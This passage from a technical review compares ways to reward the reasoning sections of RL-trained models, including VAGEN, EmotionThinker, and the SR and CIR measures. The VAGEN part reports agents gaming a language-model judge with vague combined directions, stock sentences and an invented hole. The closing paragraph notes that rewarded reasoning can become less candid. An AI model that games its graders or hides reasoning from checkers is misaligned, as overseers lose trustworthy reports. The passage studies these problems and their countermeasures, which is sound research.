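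A reward for brevity gives the model a reason to avoid summaries. An optional term in *InftyThink+* multiplies the answer reward by 1 − ((n − 1)/5)², where n is the number of rounds. A correct answer earns 1 after one round, 0.96 after two and 0.36 after five. The term roughly halved the time per problem but lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 54.0% to 50.6%. With a linear penalty, which is harsher on intermediate numbers of rounds, the model cut its rounds faster and its accuracy collapsed near the end of training.

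### Comparing a section with the facts

In *VAGEN*, the simulator recorded the true state at every turn, so Wang and colleagues could check the agent's observation and prediction directly. They first tried CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, but it missed fine spatial details. They then had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare the agent's text with the simulator's record. An accurate observation and an accurate prediction each earned up to 0.5 points, on top of the format and task rewards.

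They combined this reward with a new method that assigns credit turn by turn. The picture task has no changing state to predict, so they changed only the credit method there.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Home search | Robot arm | Picture | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format and task rewards | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| With the judged reward and new credit method | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

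Training curves for the judged reward alone also show consistent improvement, so the credit method does not explain the whole gain. Sokoban accounts for 60% of the gain. Chance may have contributed to the Sokoban result, since free reasoning on Sokoban scores 0.57 in one of the paper's tables and 0.43 in another. A 7-billion-parameter model improved even more on Sokoban, from 0.63 to 0.92, but InternVL3-2B, a smaller model from another family, rose only from 0.36 to 0.39.

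#### How agents satisfied the judge

The judge's instructions required an observation in Sokoban to relate at least two objects, such as the player and the box, which rules out a sentence like "I will look carefully." But the judge also had to accept a prediction immediately if the box was on the target, so even filler could pass on a winning turn. In the home search, an observation could name a combined direction if it included the correct one, so "forward-right" would pass whether the object was ahead or to the right. Three of the four late examples from this task use a combined direction.

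On FrozenLake, agents learned to write "The player will be at the position of the gift" in different situations. The gift is the goal, so this prediction is true only when the agent is about to reach it. In another late example, the agent described a hole that was not in the simulator's record. The judge's instructions prioritized the direction of the goal, which the agent got right, so the invented hole may not have lowered its score.

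Wang and colleagues saw this gaming most clearly in agents trained with the new credit method. A more effective training method can make a weakness in the reward easier to exploit.

To counter this, they had a language model convert each section into a list of stated facts, and a program compared these with the record. The program calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If the record contains three relationships and the agent states two, of which one is correct, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. The program also tracked the agent's most frequent sentences and subtracted 0.1 if a section repeated one and had an F1 score below 0.7. It did not penalize a stock sentence that happened to be true. The paper does not report how much gaming remained.

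A developer can avoid using a language-model judge if a program can calculate the correct content exactly, as Sin and colleagues' program did for their agents' lists of possible answers. A line such as "I will weigh the evidence carefully" would fail this check because it lists no answers. However, training on the list alone did not make the agents more accurate.

### Training a model to grade the reasoning

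Many tasks have no record of what a section should contain, but a developer can train a separate model to grade the text. In *EmotionThinker*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotion in a speech recording and explain its choice from cues such as pitch, stress and speaking rate. They rewarded correct format and answers, and also used a 3-billion-parameter grader that rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on factual alignment, interpretation, completeness and fluency.

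The grader's training set had 101,400 examples. The researchers had GPT-4o write explanations that were deliberately better or worse on each criterion. They divided each rating by 5 and took a weighted average, so the final grade ran from 0.2 to 1.

The grader can be wrong, so they reduced its influence when its grades conflicted with the answer reward. Let c be the average grade of the correct outputs in a group, and w the average grade of the wrong ones. The reasoning reward is multiplied by

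τ = 1 if c ≥ w, and e^(c − w) otherwise

If the correct outputs average 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.8, τ is 0.82. The formula is more lenient than the paper's description of τ as a gate that lets the reasoning reward contribute only when grades and answers agree. Since c − w cannot be lower than −0.8, τ never falls below 0.45, and a grader that scores a group exactly backwards keeps almost half of its influence.

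The formula does not define τ for a group in which every answer is correct. If every layout is also valid, only the grades vary. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any positive weight on the grades, so the value of τ would not matter and the grades alone would determine the advantages. In such a group, a grader can favour output A over output B from the pencil problem.

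The same division also amplifies grading errors. If half of the outputs are graded 0.9 and half 0.3, their advantages are 1 and −1. Grades of 0.82 and 0.80 would produce the same advantages, so small grading errors have their greatest effect on questions the model has already mastered.

The researchers added the reasoning reward only after the model had reached a certain accuracy, such as 50%, because several unstable rewards early in training could give the wrong signal. They report that this model gave more accurate answers and better explanations than models trained with only the format and answer rewards. But they judged the explanations on the same four criteria that the grader used, so the model had already been trained to meet them. None of the criteria measures whether the explanation influenced the answer.

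### Rewarding the link between reasoning and answer

Yu and colleagues turned their two measures of that link into rewards. In one set of runs they added SR to the answer reward, and in another they added CIR:

reward = answer reward + α · SR

reward = answer reward + β · CIR

They tried several values of α and β, and 1 worked best for both. To save computation, they calculated CIR by cutting the reasoning at ten points instead of after every token, and sampled four outputs per question instead of eight when they used SR.

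Training with either reward generally raised both measures, and final accuracy stayed close to that from training with the answer reward alone. Three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 ended with similar accuracy, although it rose more slowly at first. The researchers did not repeat the SR runs because calling the verifier was too expensive.

Both rewards made concrete steps and calculations more common. GPT-4o-mini judged this and was also the verifier for the SR reward, so the two results are not fully independent. The rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the original model almost never succeeded, since they provide no information about how to solve the task.

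A model might raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, because the verifier would then have the question in both conditions. To test for this, Yu and colleagues also measured SR after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. They did not use this stricter version as a reward.

SR also ignores whether the answer is right, so clear reasoning towards a wrong answer earns a total of 1, the same as a correct answer with reasoning that nobody could follow. Developers could avoid this by giving the SR reward only for correct answers, as some do with format rewards.

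#### The pencil problem, section by section

Neither reward would score output A higher than output B. B's work section is enough for the verifier to calculate 9, so both outputs have an SR of 1. CIR could score B higher. Suppose the model's probability of answering 9 is 0.1 until it finishes the work, and 0.9 from then on. If each word, number and symbol is one token, A finishes its work at token 31 of 49 and B at token 24 of 33. A's CIR is then about 0.33 bits, and B's is about 0.37. A scores lower because its check takes up a larger share of the reasoning, and cuts made after the work add nothing to CIR.

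Testing the sections separately would be more informative. A verifier given only A's check, with the 9 deleted, could still recover the missing number, because the 51 pencils given out and the ones left over add up to 60. B's "I have checked this and the result is correct" would give it no information about the answer.

The same test would reject A's plan because it contains no numbers. A plan is useful if it improves the work that follows, but measuring a benefit of only a few percentage points would take hundreds of continuations for every output.

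Sufficiency is a more natural test for a section that describes an image. A developer could give a second model the question and the description without the image, and reward the description if the second model answers correctly. In Sokoban, an observation that omitted a direction might leave the second model unable to choose a move. The developer would first have to remove any answer from the description, as Yu and colleagues do with reasoning. Even then, a sufficient description might not affect the original model's answer, because that model can still see the image.

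### Starting with a few good examples

Yu and colleagues also improved CIR and SR without an extra reward. They selected eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to zero and asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write solutions that a student could follow. They trained their own model to reproduce the reasoning in these solutions but not the answers, then used reinforcement learning with the usual answer reward. The table shows approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning.

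| Number of examples | CIR | SR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. On the matrix task, the model now wrote out the matrix after each step, whereas before it had just restated the operations.

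Yu and colleagues had suspected that the necessary reasoning was too different from what the model normally wrote. The improvement fits this idea, but two examples can hardly teach a new skill. They more likely led the model to use an approach it already knew, which the answer reward then reinforced because it worked. With 512 examples, the model may also have learned better methods from o3-mini, so the gain in accuracy may not come entirely from a stronger link between reasoning and answer.

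Improvement probably lasts on these tasks because the written steps help the model find the answer. A supervised start is less likely to preserve a section that the model can do without. Zheng and colleagues' model, for example, largely stopped using its parallel blocks once training rewarded only correct answers. Examples with real plans and checks would make output A more common at first, but on a problem as easy as the pencil one, the answer reward would do little to preserve those plans and checks.

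### What the checks cost

The table compares the methods on the pencil problem and their main drawbacks. The second column assumes that both outputs belong to the same group.

| Method | Would it favour output A over output B? | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing a summary to the next round | No, because the problem fits in one round | Supervised examples of the format |
| Comparison with a known state | Only if a record of the correct plan and check exists | A simulator and a judge |
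| Trained grader | Probably | 101,400 graded examples |
| SR for the whole reasoning block | No | Two verifier calls per output |
| CIR for the whole reasoning block | No, and it may favour B | Ten forced answers per output |
| SR for the check section alone | Yes | Two verifier calls per section |
| Supervised start | It makes A more likely at first but does not score outputs | Solutions from a stronger model |

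Passing summaries between rounds takes the least computing time of these checks. Because each round has a short context, a training step in *InftyThink+* took about 225 seconds, compared with about 300 for ordinary long reasoning. The method also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 21.5 percentage points during reinforcement learning, compared with 12.1 points without summaries. But it requires problems long enough to need several rounds.

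Judges take more compute. In *VAGEN*, the judge processed about 23 million tokens for Sokoban and as many for FrozenLake, on top of roughly 40 hours of GPU time for each game. For the SR reward, one pass through Yu and colleagues' 20,000 training questions, with four outputs each, takes 160,000 verifier calls per task. CIR uses no outside model, but the model being trained must generate the extra answers.

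The judged reward in *VAGEN*, the trained grader in *EmotionThinker* and the SR and CIR rewards did not clearly lower final accuracy, so their main risk is that models learn to satisfy the checker. Developers can limit this if they keep reading the outputs and change the judge's instructions when they find a loophole. Rewarding the content of reasoning can also make it less candid, since a model may learn to leave out anything the checker would mark down.
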